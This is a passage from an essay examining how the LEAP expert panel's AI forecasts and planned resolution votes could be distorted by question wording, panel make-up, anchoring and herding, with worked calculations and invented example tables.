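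The error matters more for the number itself. Only a handful of the paper's 18 questions are about AI progress in general, and titotal points out that people tend to pick single findings out of long reports. An automatically generated summary in the comments under *Introducing LEAP* does this, giving a 23% chance of very rapid, "AGI-like" progress. Anyone who puts that figure into a plan or model may be using a probability the experts never gave.

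### Asking both questions

As a remedy, titotal proposes asking about the event and the panel separately. Respondents would first say how likely they think slow, moderate and rapid progress are. They would then give the chance that each scenario will be the panel's most common answer, allowing for the possibility that the panel is wrong. Finally, for each scenario, they would estimate what share of the panel would agree with them if they judged that scenario to have happened.

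The institute couldn't score the first answer, but it already asks unscored questions, such as the one about the technological Richter scale. It could give the second a Brier score once the votes are counted. The third is harder to score than titotal suggests, because it depends on what the forecaster believes in 2030. The institute would have to ask her which scenario she thinks came true, and could then score only her prediction for that scenario.

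The third question also omits *b*, the support for "rapid" when progress is not rapid, which the formula needs along with *a*, the support for "rapid" when progress is rapid. A forecaster might expect 70% of the panel to vote "moderate" in a moderate world without saying whether the other 30% will vote "slow" or "rapid". Asking for the full split in each scenario would supply *b* and let researchers check whether a person's answers are consistent. For example, someone who gives rapid progress a 10% chance, and expects 80% support for "rapid" if it happens and 10% if it doesn't, should predict an average vote share of 17% for "rapid", so if she says 40%, she has probably misunderstood something.

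Asking all of these questions would make the survey longer. LEAP's experts already spend a median of 44 minutes on each survey, and Murphy warned that a heavier burden makes the answers worse. For that reason, titotal would accept dropping either of the two questions about the panel. The best two to keep are the questions about the forecaster's own probability and the chance that the panel will choose each scenario. Both are short and have genuine probabilities as answers, and seeing them side by side would alert respondents to the difference.

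### Reading the forecast of AGI

LEAP's later question about AGI did ask for a probability, so it avoids the problem with vote shares. But the median year of 2050 in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* is easy to misread, because it assumes that a majority of the panel will agree before 2100, which the median expert considers 80% likely.

Let *F*(*t*) be the chance that agreement comes by year *t*, assuming it comes at all. The overall chance is 80% of that, so it reaches one half when

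0.8 × *F*(*t*) = 0.5, so *F*(*t*) = 0.625.

The overall median is thus the 62.5th percentile of the conditional forecast. The median expert gave 2050 for the 50th percentile and 2065 for the 75th, so the 62.5th falls around 2057 if every year in between is equally likely. If the earlier years are somewhat likelier, the date is perhaps a year earlier.

The same calculation moves the year with a 25% chance from 2039 to about 2042. The year with a 75% chance corresponds to the 93.75th percentile, which lies somewhere between 2065 and 2100, but three points on a curve are too few to narrow that range. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, so their overall median must be later than the 2047 in the headlines.

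The size of the correction depends on how likely agreement is. A forecaster with the same conditional dates but a 95% chance of agreement would have an overall median of about 2052. With a 60% chance, the median would be later than 2065. Below 50%, there would be no median before 2100, and a conditional date of 2050 would be very misleading about that person's beliefs.

The figure of 2057 also combines a group's median answers to separate questions, a shortcut that can produce large errors. The table gives an example with three invented experts.

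| Expert | Chance of agreement before 2100 | Median year if it comes | Chance by 2050 if it comes | Overall chance by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 2050 | 50% | 20% |
| B | 80% | 2040 | 60% | 48% |
| C | 100% | 2080 | 15% | 15% |
| Group median | 80% | 2050 | 50% | 20% |

Multiplying the group medians gives 0.8 × 0.5 = 40% for agreement by 2050, twice the true group median of 20%. The table exaggerates the likely error because the expert who is surest of agreement also expects it last. In reality, the people most confident of AGI probably expect it soonest, in which case multiplying the medians works much better. The institute could avoid the problem by calculating an overall date for each panelist and reporting the median of those dates.

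Even then, 2057 would be the predicted date of the panel's vote that AGI exists. An expert who thinks the panel will take five years to recognize AGI would expect AGI itself in about 2052, while one who thinks the panel will declare it too early would expect AGI after the vote.

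## How well do experts and the public judge what AI can already do?

Voters in a resolution poll have to describe the AI systems that exist when the poll takes place, which requires different knowledge from forecasting. A researcher who badly misjudged in 2025 how fast AI would improve may still recognise in 2030 how much it has improved, and a superforecaster with an excellent record may never have used the systems in question. We therefore can't infer from forecasting records how likely a panel is to recognise rapid progress, or to report it when it hasn't happened. Evidence of how people judge whether AI has already done something is a better guide.

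### Had the 2016 milestones happened?

In 2016 the research group AI Impacts asked machine-learning researchers when AI would be able to do various things, including 32 narrow tasks such as writing a high-school history essay and beating the best human players at the computer game StarCraft II. For each task, respondents gave the number of years until there was a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance that AI could do it. Six and a half years later, Levermore (2023) judged in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”* that AI could do ten of the 32 tasks. He was 90% confident that the right number was between seven and fifteen.

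This is a wide range for a count of narrow tasks with written definitions. Judging was difficult partly because a task counted as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it within a year, even if none had chosen to. Judges therefore had to guess what laboratories could have built, as well as look at what they had built. Levermore counted only public results, which he thinks probably made his count too low, because laboratories may have kept some achievements to themselves.

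A reader working on a similar project compared notes with him in the comments and disagreed about five tasks: transcribing speech, translating, playing StarCraft, writing the essay, and explaining a program's moves in a game. If they agreed about everything else, they matched on 27 of the 32 tasks, or 84%. That is much higher than the 56% or so expected if each had given the same numbers of yes and no verdicts at random.

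Some of these disputes were about wording. The AI program AlphaStar could beat 99.8% of human StarCraft players but not the champions, and "the best human players" could mean professionals in general or the very best of them. The second judge withdrew his objection about the transcription task because he had misremembered it as requiring the skill of the best human transcribers, when it required only that of a typical person. Two sorting tasks were also disputed. The survey described one of them as a task for a system given only a definition of a sorted list and some examples of sorting. Language models had read plenty of sorting code during training, and a researcher at AI Impacts thought this disqualified them. Levermore thought the restriction applied to the instructions for the task, not to the training.

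Other disputes were about evidence, and neither judge had much. The second judge had tried ChatGPT on a few translations and thought it was as good as a bilingual person. Levermore asked three bilingual friends, who all thought they translated web pages better than AI. For the essay, Levermore relied partly on a teacher who had given two of ChatGPT's history essays at most 9 out of 20. These checks were casual, but a panelist with a dozen other questions to answer would probably check less.

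Levermore eventually changed two verdicts, StarCraft to no and explaining moves to yes, which left the total at ten. The experts' Brier score worsened from 0.19 to 0.21 because they had expected AI to master StarCraft sooner than explaining moves. If they gave StarCraft a probability *s* and explaining moves a probability *e*, swapping the two verdicts adds 2(*s* − *e*)/32 to the average score. For example, probabilities of 50% for StarCraft and 10% for explaining moves would add 0.025.

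The essay verdict was also close. Microsoft's Bing chatbot, released just after his cut-off date, seemed able to write a good enough essay, and counting it would have raised the score again, to 0.24. Three debatable verdicts could therefore change the score by 0.05. In the revised version, the same gap separates the real forecasts (0.21) from an imaginary set in which every date came 1.5 times later (0.26). Counting the essay would also have raised the later set's score, to 0.29, so the gap between the two sets would have stayed at about 0.05.

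Lecture slides from Wellesley College give dates for some of the same milestones. They list 2019 as the year AI mastered poker, which fits Levermore's verdict, but give no date for explaining moves, which he counts as done. The slides are undated and may simply predate his verdict.

The exercise became well known because experts had expected about nine milestones to be met and ten were, which is evidence of forecasting skill. A 2022 survey, in which AI Impacts asked about the milestones again, is better evidence of how well researchers knew the present. For many tasks that Levermore thought AI could already do, the median respondent still gave a future date. After only a quick look at the data, he concluded that if his verdicts were right, the experts knew surprisingly little about recent developments across their field. Alternatively, since the survey asked for a number of years, respondents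 may have put one or two where they should have put zero. Some may also have applied a stricter standard than he did.

### What researchers say about current systems

AI researchers typically work in one area of the field and read about the rest. A Gizmodo article about a report on the state of AI research quotes the view that the public and scientists, including AI researchers, underestimate today's best systems, with perceptions a year or two behind the technology. This is an impression rather than a measurement, but it fits the answers from 2022.

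A lag that long can matter a great deal. LEAP's survey of April and May 2026 asked about a benchmark from METR, an organisation that measures the length of software tasks AI systems can complete, based on how long the tasks would take a human expert. When the survey opened on 20 April, the record for tasks completed with 80% reliability was 1.5 hours. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added a model that reached 3 hours and 6 minutes, according to *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The record had doubled while panelists were answering, so anyone who relied on the figure in the question was out of date.

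Some survey results that seem to measure opinions about current AI are actually forecasts. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports that 76% of respondents to a survey by AAAI, a scientific society for AI, thought that scaling up existing approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Someone could make this forecast about a research method whether they thought existing systems were very close to AGI or nowhere near it.

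For an October 2025 report, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) used expert interviews, a literature review and a workshop to identify eight limitations that kept AI systems from automating most cognitive work. It also described the evidence that would indicate progress on each, which makes it easier to check later whether a limitation has gone. LEAP's planned vote on seven limitations will produce a percentage for each, but panelists can vote "serious" without saying what would change their minds.

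LEAP's experts also made factual claims about the present when they explained their forecasts, and Murphy and colleagues checked a few of them in footnotes. One expert wrote that scores on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath had been rising by about five points every couple of months. The best score had gone from 1% in June 2024 to 29% in August 2025, which is about four points every two months. Another said that no AI-discovered drug appeared to have entered the last phase of clinical trials, which was true at the time. A third claimed that the length of task AI can complete was growing four- to tenfold a year, which Murphy and colleagues considered likely but uncertain. The fourth said that about a quarter of American adults go to therapy, which they traced to a figure of 23% that included people who only took medication. These are respectable results, but four claims quoted in a paper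 are not a random sample, and all four concern published figures, which are easier to judge than the quality of an AI system's work.

The same survey contains an example of that harder kind of judgement. In 2025, LEAP's experts forecast whether AI would solve or help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem. One mathematician on the panel wrote that AI could get new results with known techniques but seemed unable to do really creative mathematics. Another panelist had become much more optimistic because an OpenAI researcher had announced what the panelist took to be the first confirmed case of new mathematical reasoning by a language model. Both were describing the AI systems of 2025, and they may not have disagreed about the facts, since a result can be new without being very creative.

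Murphy and colleagues also noticed that experts who gave high probabilities tended to read "substantially assist" broadly, counting anything that meaningfully sped up human research. Those who gave low probabilities tended to apply the stricter test in the rules, that people probably couldn't have found the solution without AI. If this pattern is general, people who expect fast progress will also be the quickest to say it has happened. A poll of the panel would then partly measure its members' existing outlook, even though they were all judging the same systems.

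### Had the slow scenario already happened?

People have disagreed about whether AI has already reached the "slow" scenario that LEAP describes for 2030. According to Murphy, some thought in 2025 that it had. Bouchard considered that scenario close to AGI. A commenter under *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* called it "crazy" to say the scenario had already happened, since it requires AI to resolve most customer complaints and to write songs as good as a major label's.

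Benjamin Tereick, who had recommended a large grant to the institute, wrote that most of the slow scenario seemed close to what AI could already do. He took it to describe AI that does some of the tasks in people's jobs but doesn't replace the workers. Bouchard, reading the same four paragraphs, listed several kinds of automated worker, including research assistants, customer service staff and travel agents.

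Bouchard suggested some reasons for such differences. Some people count a capability once AI can do the task minimally, such as writing a novel nobody wants to read, while others expect a good novel. Some are satisfied if AI succeeds half the time, while others want it to be as reliable as a person. Readers may also treat the listed tasks as everything the AI can do, or as examples of a much wider ability. The institute had tried to rule out some of these interpretations by requiring professional reliability at a professional's cost, but people still disagreed.

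These disagreements could easily carry over to the vote in December 2030. A panelist who thought AI had reached the slow scenario in 2025 will probably vote "moderate" or "rapid" after five more years of progress, while one who reads the scenarios as Bouchard did might vote "slow" on the same systems.

The institute tested a version of the question with a section on current capabilities, but that section makes the survey longer. A shorter check would be to ask panelists every year which scenario currently fits best. Their answers would show how much they disagreed about the same systems before any forecast depended on their judgment. If a third of the panel already said "moderate" in a year when the rest said "slow", readers would have reason to distrust a close result in 2030.

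### The AGI claims of September 2026

OpenAI launched its model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. At the press briefing its president, Greg Brockman, said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". He also called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a report of the briefing quoted in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026). Three days later Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, said on social media that AGI had arrived.

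According to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, Brockman also expected that people looking back in a couple of years would date the creation of AGI to about this time, and perhaps to this model. His prediction could be correct even if people say this because the word "AGI" has come to mean less.

Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* points out that OpenAI's launch materials contained no formal claim of AGI. The company's charter requires AGI to be highly autonomous and to outperform people at "most economically valuable work". Astra scored 59.3% on a test of realistic office tasks and 41.4% on a test of automating workflows with several steps. These scores suggest that it often fails at such tasks, but neither measures the share of economically valuable work that Astra does better than people. A panelist applying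 the charter's definition would have to guess that share from the scores.

The most discussed result came from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that puts an AI system into unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions. Human testers solve essentially all of them. The same Astra model scored 99.9% with software that let it keep its reasoning from one move to the next, and 62.7% with the standard software, which removes that reasoning after every move. Business Standard compares keeping the reasoning to a person remembering what he has just tried, which makes it seem fair. The standard software makes it easier to compare models from different companies. Two careful panelists could therefore disagree about whether Astra learns new games as well as people do, depending on which result they considered more relevant.

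The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, declined to treat even the higher score as proof of AGI. The benchmark's environments are closed and follow fixed rules, unlike the real world. Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of claims about language models, objected that Huang had offered no definition and too little evidence. Marcus estimated that Astra might meet one or two of the ten criteria he drew up with the policy researcher Miles Brundage. Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada* (2026) adds that their list is a proposal, not an accepted standard.

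All of these people could see the published results, but they mostly disagreed about what the results would have to show, so another benchmark score might not have changed many minds. The disagreement predated Astra. Fortune (2026) reported in January that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said AI was already starting to move past human-level AGI. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, gave AGI a 50% chance within the decade and thought it might need one or two more breakthroughs. He said AI systems still lacked, among other things, the ability to keep learning and a good long-term memory.

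The people who said yes had a commercial interest in that answer. OpenAI makes Astra, and Huang said in his post that OpenAI had trained it on more than 100,000 of Nvidia's units. Siegler argues that AGI has become a marketing term. The people who said yes could still be right, and critics who have long doubted the technology have reputations at stake too. But these interests are a good reason to prefer a panel chosen in advance to whoever speaks up after a product launch. A headline such as Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) could be accurate whether a tenth of experts rejected the claim or nine tenths did.

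LEAP's definition of AGI is stricter than most of those in the argument, because AI would fail it by falling short of strong professionals in a single office occupation. None of the results above comes close to testing whether AI matches them in every one. In the spring of 2026, the panel's median forecast was that AGI would arrive in 2050, if it came before 2100 at all, which suggests that very few of its experts thought AGI already existed. Unless Astra changed a lot of minds, a LEAP vote that autumn would have gone against Brockman and Huang. But LEAP's panelists would have been answering a different question from the one Brockman and Huang answered, and a panel voting on "AGI" without a definition might well have split.

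### How the panel's make-up can decide a vote

LEAP's 339 experts are 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 AI policy specialists. When Murphy and colleagues report forecasts, they give each of the four fields the same total weight so that the larger policy group doesn't count for more. The result of a close vote could depend on whether the answers were weighted this way. The table shows an invented vote on whether AGI exists.

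| Field | Experts | Voting yes (invented) | Share voting yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 76 | 30 | 39% |
| AI industry | 76 | 46 | 61% |
| Economics | 68 | 24 | 35% |
| AI policy | 119 | 71 | 60% |
| All experts, counted equally | 339 | 171 | 50.4% |

If every expert counts equally, the vote is 171 to 168 that AGI has arrived. Weighting the same answers about the same AI systems so that every field counts equally puts the yes share at 48.7%, which changes the result to no.

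The people who joined the panel also differ from those the institute invited. Among respondents to the first survey, 28% had ties to effective altruism, compared with 14% of those invited. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to direct resources to where they do the most good and takes a strong interest in the risks of advanced AI. For both groups, the institute defined these ties broadly enough to include anyone whose work focuses on AI safety. People from the top AI laboratories made up 18% of those invited and 8% of those who responded.

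To see how this could matter, suppose that 70% of the experts with ties to effective altruism vote yes, and 44% of the others. The total is

0.28 × 70% + 0.72 × 44% = 51.3%

with the panel as it responded, and

0.14 × 70% + 0.86 × 44% = 47.6%

with the proportions of the invitation list. In general, the vote moves by 0.14 times the difference between the two groups, so it takes a difference of 26 points to move it by almost four. Giving the laboratories their full share might push it back up, if their employees are more inclined to say yes.

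Murphy and colleagues tested whether these imbalances affected the forecasts. They used raking, a method from opinion polling that adjusts people's weights until the panel matches the invitation list on several characteristics at once, including age, experience, education, ties to effective altruism and work at a top laboratory. The group's median forecast typically didn't change at all. This is reassuring about the forecasts, but it doesn't show that a verdict would stay the same after reweighting.

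One reason is that a small shift can matter much more in a vote than in a median forecast. The paper reports the effect of reweighting in standard deviations, a unit for how widely the panel's answers spread. In the first survey, a quarter of the experts' median forecasts fell by at least 0.07 standard deviations, and the largest fall in any of the three surveys was 0.38. A shift of 0.07 would matter little in a forecast of AI's electricity use. But when a panel splits almost evenly between yes and no, the standard deviation of the votes is about 50 percentage points, so a shift of 0.07 would be about 3.5 points and a shift of 0.38 about 19. The comparison is rough because a median forecast and a vote share respond differently to new weights. A median can also stay the same while opinions change, especially if many people give the same round number.

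On the other hand, weights matter only if the groups disagree, and LEAP's experts mostly didn't disagree by field. Of 408 comparisons between the forecasts of different fields, 32 (7.8%) were statistically significant, not much more than the 5% expected by chance. If their verdicts are as similar as their forecasts, the mix of fields will change the result only when the vote is very close. But the groups are small, so real differences could have gone unnoticed. Experts who agree about when AI will reach some level may also disagree about how strictly to read a definition.

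Reweighting also can't correct for differences that nobody recorded. Of the potential respondents on the institute's full list, 57 of the 1,640 from industry (3.5%) and 96 of the 881 from policy (11%) took part. People who agree to fill in a monthly survey about AI may think about it differently from colleagues of the same age in the same job. For example, they may follow the news more closely, which would make them better judges but less representative of their colleagues.

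A panel of typical experts may not be a panel of good judges. Employees of the top laboratories can use models before the public does and know where they fail, so a panel with few of them lacks useful knowledge. But they also have a personal stake in the answer, because a vote on AGI would partly be a vote on their own employers' products. Twenty of LEAP's industry experts worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. It would help if the institute published these employees' votes separately, so readers could see whether the result depended on them.

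### When a public poll is the measurement

Some forecasts are about people rather than AI, such as LEAP's forecast of how many American adults will report using AI companions every day. A good poll of adults measures this directly, because the forecast is about what people will report. If 15% of a representative sample report daily use, the answer is 15%, give or take the sampling error.

But readers usually want to know how many people really use AI companions. Even the opening summary of Murphy and colleagues' paper leaves out the self-reporting and gives a forecast that AI will "provide daily companionship for 15% of adults". Self-reports can misstate actual use in two ways. Some users will deny it, perhaps from embarrassment. One LEAP panelist thought that many people would see relying on an AI companion as a kind of failure. Others will say yes even though they use AI for companionship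 less than daily, or not at all.

Suppose that 20% of daily users deny it and 2% of everyone else wrongly says yes. If 6% of adults are really daily users, the poll will show

0.06 × 80% + 0.94 × 2% = 6.7%.

If the true figure is 15%, the poll will show 13.7%. Both errors are small, but together they make use appear to double when it has grown two and a half times. If embarrassment fades as AI companions become common, the reported figure will grow faster than the real one. Records from the companies that run the companions could help separate real growth from reporting error, though they would have to distinguish companionship from other conversation.

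Self-reports are much less reliable when people don't know what they are using. Murphy and colleagues cite one poll in which fewer than half of Americans reported using AI products, and another which found that in a given week 99% used navigation apps, streaming services, social media or similar tools that rely on AI. Both could be accurate, but a forecast that "60% of Americans will use AI every week" would fail if settled by the first poll and succeed if settled by the second. The companionship question is safer because most people who confide in a chatbot know it is a machine.

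A poll can also directly measure the outcome of a forecast about feelings. In LEAP's spring 2026 survey, 66.7% of the public and 68.4% of experts expected AI to make Americans worse at forming meaningful relationships over the next 20 years, compared with 50.9% of superforecasters. A poll in 2046 could show whether people feel that AI has had this effect, but not whether it actually has, because respondents would have to compare themselves with people who grew up without AI.

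### When the public is only a judge

Most members of the public have used a chatbot for their own purposes. From this they learn something about how it handles recipes or school essays, but little about whether AI can do the work of a strong tax lawyer or design a solar cell. Many people also seem not to notice AI when it works in the background, since 99% use tools that rely on AI but only a minority say they use it. A public poll on AI's capabilities may therefore give too much weight to chatbots and to whatever has been in the news.

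A bigger sample doesn't solve this, because the extra respondents won't have seen the evidence either. But one advantage of polling the public rather than a panel of specialists is that few respondents earn their living from AI or have a public position to defend.

To check the quality of the public's answers, Murphy and colleagues split 832 members of LEAP's public sample into a more accurate and a less accurate half, based on their answers to 24 earlier questions about events less than six months away. The more accurate half expected less AI progress than the other half in 28% of the forecasts and more in 22%, with no clear difference in the rest. So careless answers don't seem to push the public's forecasts strongly in one direction. But the earlier questions were about topics like the weather and share prices, and accuracy on those doesn't show that anyone can judge an AI system.

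Everyday users are sometimes the right judges of a capability. If the claim is that AI can resolve most customer complaints, the customers know whether it resolved theirs. If the claim is that an AI-written song is as good as one from a record label, a blind test with ordinary listeners is better evidence than a computer scientist's opinion. In both cases people are reporting on their own experience, which they can't do when asked the general question of whether AGI exists.

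Consciousness is the hardest case. A chatbot can talk fluently about its feelings because it has learned from text in which people talk about theirs, so a conversation with it is weak evidence of whether it is conscious. Specialists have theories of consciousness but no agreed test for it. A poll could settle a forecast that half of adults in 2035 will believe some AI system is conscious. If the forecast is that some AI system will be conscious, the same poll would measure only how many people believe it, and a company could raise that number by giving its chatbot a warmer voice.

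## How do anchoring and herding distort the verdict?

Anchoring occurs when a number or scenario that people have just seen pulls their answers towards it. Herding occurs when people move their answers towards what others say or what they expect others to say. Either can push most of a panel in the same direction.

### How a displayed number pulls the answer

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described the classic demonstration of anchoring in 1974. They spun a wheel of fortune, rigged to stop at 10 or 65, and asked people whether the percentage of United Nations countries that were African was higher or lower than that number, and then what the percentage was. The median answer was 25% among people who had seen 10 and 45% among those who had seen 65. The 55-point difference between the anchors therefore produced a 20-point difference between the median answers, or about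 36% as much.

Voters in a resolution poll may also see numbers, such as LEAP's 2% baseline for work hours with generative AI, which researchers later revised to a midpoint of 4.1%. Suppose the panel has to estimate the 2030 figure itself, and anchors affect its answer as strongly as the wheel did. Replacing 2% with 4.1% on the ballot would raise the answer by only about 0.8 points (0.36 × 2.1), but replacing it with the experts' old forecast of 18% would raise the answer by nearly six points, towards the forecast the poll is supposed to test.

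A baseline from a good study is also evidence, unlike a number from a spun wheel, so voters may be right to stay near it. It helps explain which quantity the question is about. Old forecasts and earlier poll results don't help define the question, so the organisers can leave them off the ballot. Leaving them off won't fully prevent anchoring, because the institute publishes its results and panelists can look them up. If an annual vote on AGI came out at 48% one year, many panelists would know that figure the next year, even if the ballot left it out.

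### Percentages and odds

The format in which people answer can affect their estimates far more than a baseline does. In a survey the Forecasting Research Institute reported in 2023, 912 college graduates gave the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, and their median answer was 5%. In a follow-up with people from the same sample, the institute first listed ten events with known odds, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), death by lightning (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). It then asked for answers in the form "a 1-in-X chance". The median fell to 1 in 15 million. For extinction caused by AI, it fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million.

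Bouchard's *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* cites the 750,000-fold difference between the two answers about extinction in general as proof that wording can change answers enormously. But the follow-up changed both the form of the answer and the list of examples. People usually hear percentages used for elections and odds used for lotteries, so the form alone might suggest how large the answer should be. People may also have started from an example, since the answer of 1 in 15 million is not far beyond the odds listed for the future president. To separate the two explanations, researchers could give another group the same examples as percentages, such as 0.0003% for lightning.

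The institute made this comparison only with the public. Experts and superforecasters are more used to probabilities and would probably move less, but even a shift a thousand times smaller would be a factor of 750, enough to turn the experts' median of 6% into about 1 in 12,500.

Katja Grace, who leads AI Impacts, runs a survey in which AI researchers give a median chance of 5% or 10% that advanced AI causes human extinction or something similarly bad. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* she explains why she doubts that these respondents really mean a tiny number. Someone who believes 0.0001% and thinks they must enter a whole number would enter 0 or 1, not 5. Many respondents gave 10% or more, and it would be strange if they were all trying to express a tiny chance. Respondents who had thought a lot about the subject gave numbers similar to or slightly higher than the others did, even though they had had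 more time to compare the risk with other rare events.

The first argument counts against rounding but not against anchoring. A person who has never estimated the chance of extinction has nothing to round, and may choose a number that looks normal in a percentage box. The last argument is stronger. Grace also points out that, as far as she knows, researchers have seen the effect only once, and that nobody has shown that the lower answers are more accurate.

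### Every task or every occupation

AI Impacts tests the effect of wording by randomly assigning respondents different versions of a question. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the results of its 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers. The survey asked some of them when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and others when machines could be built to do the same for every occupation. Occupations consist of tasks, so the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks. Yet the median dates were 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations.

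Slow adoption by employers shouldn't explain the 69-year gap, because both versions of the question told respondents to consider "feasibility, not adoption". But respondents may have missed this instruction. Sarma and colleagues describe full automation of labour as requiring economic deployment, so even careful readers can get that impression.

The two versions also differed in other ways. Only the tasks question told respondents to assume that no major disruption would hold up science. The occupations question came after several others about particular jobs, and thinking about how long it would take to automate a surgeon's work may make people more cautious in predicting when all occupations will be automated. The researchers list these possibilities and say they don't know what caused the gap.

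Whether respondents answered in years or probabilities also affected their forecasts. Half were given a probability and supplied a number of years, and the other half did the reverse. The table shows the median answers before any statistical processing, from *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024).

| What machines can do | Years until a 50% chance | Chance within a given number of years |
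|---|---|---|
| Every task | 20 | 30% within 20 years; 50% within 40 |
| Every occupation | 70 | 2% within 20 years; 10% within 50 |

For tasks, an even chance was 20 years away in one question format and 40 in the other. The same thing happened with single jobs. People asked for the probability that AI could replace retail salespeople by 2043 gave a median of 50%. Among people asked for the year when the chance would be 50%, about 85% named 2043 or earlier. If the two groups had the same beliefs and the format made no difference, only about half would have named a year that early.

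The headline date of 2050 in LEAP's forecast of a vote on AGI came from asking people for a year. If the institute had asked for the chance of agreement by 2050, the same people might well have given a forecast that implied a later date.

The gap between the forecast dates for tasks and occupations has persisted. AI Impacts collected answers to its latest survey in December 2024 and published them in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article, the dates are now 2042 for tasks and 2098 for occupations. The gap has shrunk to 56 years, its first time below 60 in four surveys, but the researchers still can't fully explain it.

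People who cite these surveys mostly mention the earlier date, which is the one for tasks. Adamczewski looked at 20 articles that cited the 2023 results and found seven that gave a date for tasks or occupations. Six gave only the date for tasks, and one gave both. A future voter who vaguely remembers what experts expected will therefore probably remember the earlier date, and may judge AI against it.

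Some changes of wording have no such effect. AI Impacts also randomly assigned three versions of its question about extinction or similar disempowerment. One asked only about humans losing control of AI, and another only about the next 100 years, but in 2023 the medians were all 5% or 10%. It's hard to tell in advance which changes will matter. Adamczewski mentions the view that expert opinion is "undefined or unstable" where answers depend so much on wording. If that is true of a verdict, the poll partly creates the opinion it reports.

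### Was the "slow" scenario an anchor?

Bouchard thought the amount of progress in LEAP's "slow" scenario anchored everyone's answers. A respondent who expected very little progress might come to see dishwashing robots as the pessimistic view and raise her answers. Bouchard would have made stagnation, or only modest improvement, the lowest scenario. She later argued that "slow" was too fast, citing Metaculus forecasters who expected household robots of roughly this kind only in mid-2032.

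Murphy replied that the panelists were sophisticated enough to understand "best matching" and that more scenarios would have made the survey longer. He also called LEAP a portfolio of questions and said that other questions in it, such as the one about the technological Richter scale, leave room for very low expectations. He granted that framing always has some influence and said that the institute was testing for it within LEAP.

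His first point addresses a different complaint. As Bouchard told him, knowing the rules doesn't protect anyone from anchoring. A panelist can understand that stagnation counts as "slow" and still let the three descriptions shape her idea of what is normal.

Tereick offered a better defence. If the scenarios had raised the answers a lot, those answers should conflict with the panel's answers to LEAP's other questions, and he didn't think they did. He also noted that the average for "slow" was only 28%, so most respondents apparently didn't see it as an extremely high bar. Bouchard replied that a low figure can't rule out an effect if the framing may have lowered it. She compared Tereick's reasoning to judging a drug without a control group. She is right that one version of a question can't settle whether the framing changed the answers, though a detailed comparison with the other questions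 could give some evidence. Tereick agreed that an option for progress slower than all three scenarios might have improved the question.

A scenario's label, as well as its description, may influence respondents. One commenter objected that calling the lowest option "slow" steers how people think about the capabilities in it. The institute could easily test this by calling the scenarios A, B and C for half of the respondents.

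### Would a verdict move in the same way?

The experiments on extinction and automation concern forecasts, so applying them to verdicts is an inference. Voters in 2030 will be able to try the AI systems they are judging, and people generally rely less on an anchor when they know the subject. Voters deciding whether AGI exists also don't give a percentage, so the problem with tiny probabilities doesn't arise.

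But people can misreport even what they know well. In a 1985 study by the psychologist Norbert Schwarz and colleagues, Germans reported how much television they watched each day. Some chose from a list that ran from half an hour or less to more than two and a half hours, and 16% of them picked the top answer. Others got a list whose lowest answer was two and a half hours or less, and 38% of them reported watching more than that. People seem to treat the middle of a list as normal and judge their own answer against it. LEAP's scenarios also form a scale with a middle, and a panelist who is unsure how to sum up AI progress may choose "moderate" for the same reason.

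The effect of asking about tasks rather than occupations seems even more likely to carry over to later polls. On the same day in 2040, a panel might agree that AI can do every occupation but not that it can do every task, or the reverse, depending on what its members think of when they read each word.

A question that distorts the vote can still be fair to forecasters if its wording doesn't change. LEAP's panelists saw the three descriptions when they predicted the 2030 vote, so they could allow for a pull towards the middle. The result can still mislead readers who take it as a plain description of AI. Changing the wording shortly before the vote would be worse for forecasters, because they would have predicted the answer to a different question.

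Randomised wording can measure the distortion, but a panel of experts is small for this purpose. Suppose 277 experts vote and half of them get each version. If opinion is close to evenly divided, chance alone typically produces a difference of about six points between the halves, since

√(0.25/138 + 0.25/139) ≈ 0.06.

The institute would need a gap of about 12 points to be fairly confident that the wording caused it. With LEAP's roughly 1,400 members of the public, about five points would be enough, though the public may react to wording differently from experts.

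The organisers also need a rule for when the versions disagree. Adamczewski combined the answers about tasks and occupations, giving each equal weight, and got an even chance by 2073. That may be a reasonable headline for a survey, but forecasters can't predict a blended figure unless they know in advance how it will be calculated. It would be simpler to let one fixed wording decide the outcome and test the alternatives in an earlier year, when no forecast depends on the answer.

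### Why panelists follow one another

An economist on the panel voting on whether AI progress has been rapid might follow others for several reasons, and each reason calls for a different remedy.

A panelist may learn from other people. If she has never seen a household robot and a roboticist tells her that such robots work well, it is sensible to believe him. This can improve her vote, but if 50 panelists rely on the same roboticist, their 50 votes reflect only one person's observation.

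A respondent may also conform, voting with the others despite privately disagreeing. In Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s, participants compared the lengths of lines after hearing several actors all give the same obviously wrong answer. They repeated that answer about a third of the time, but much less often when they could write their answers privately.

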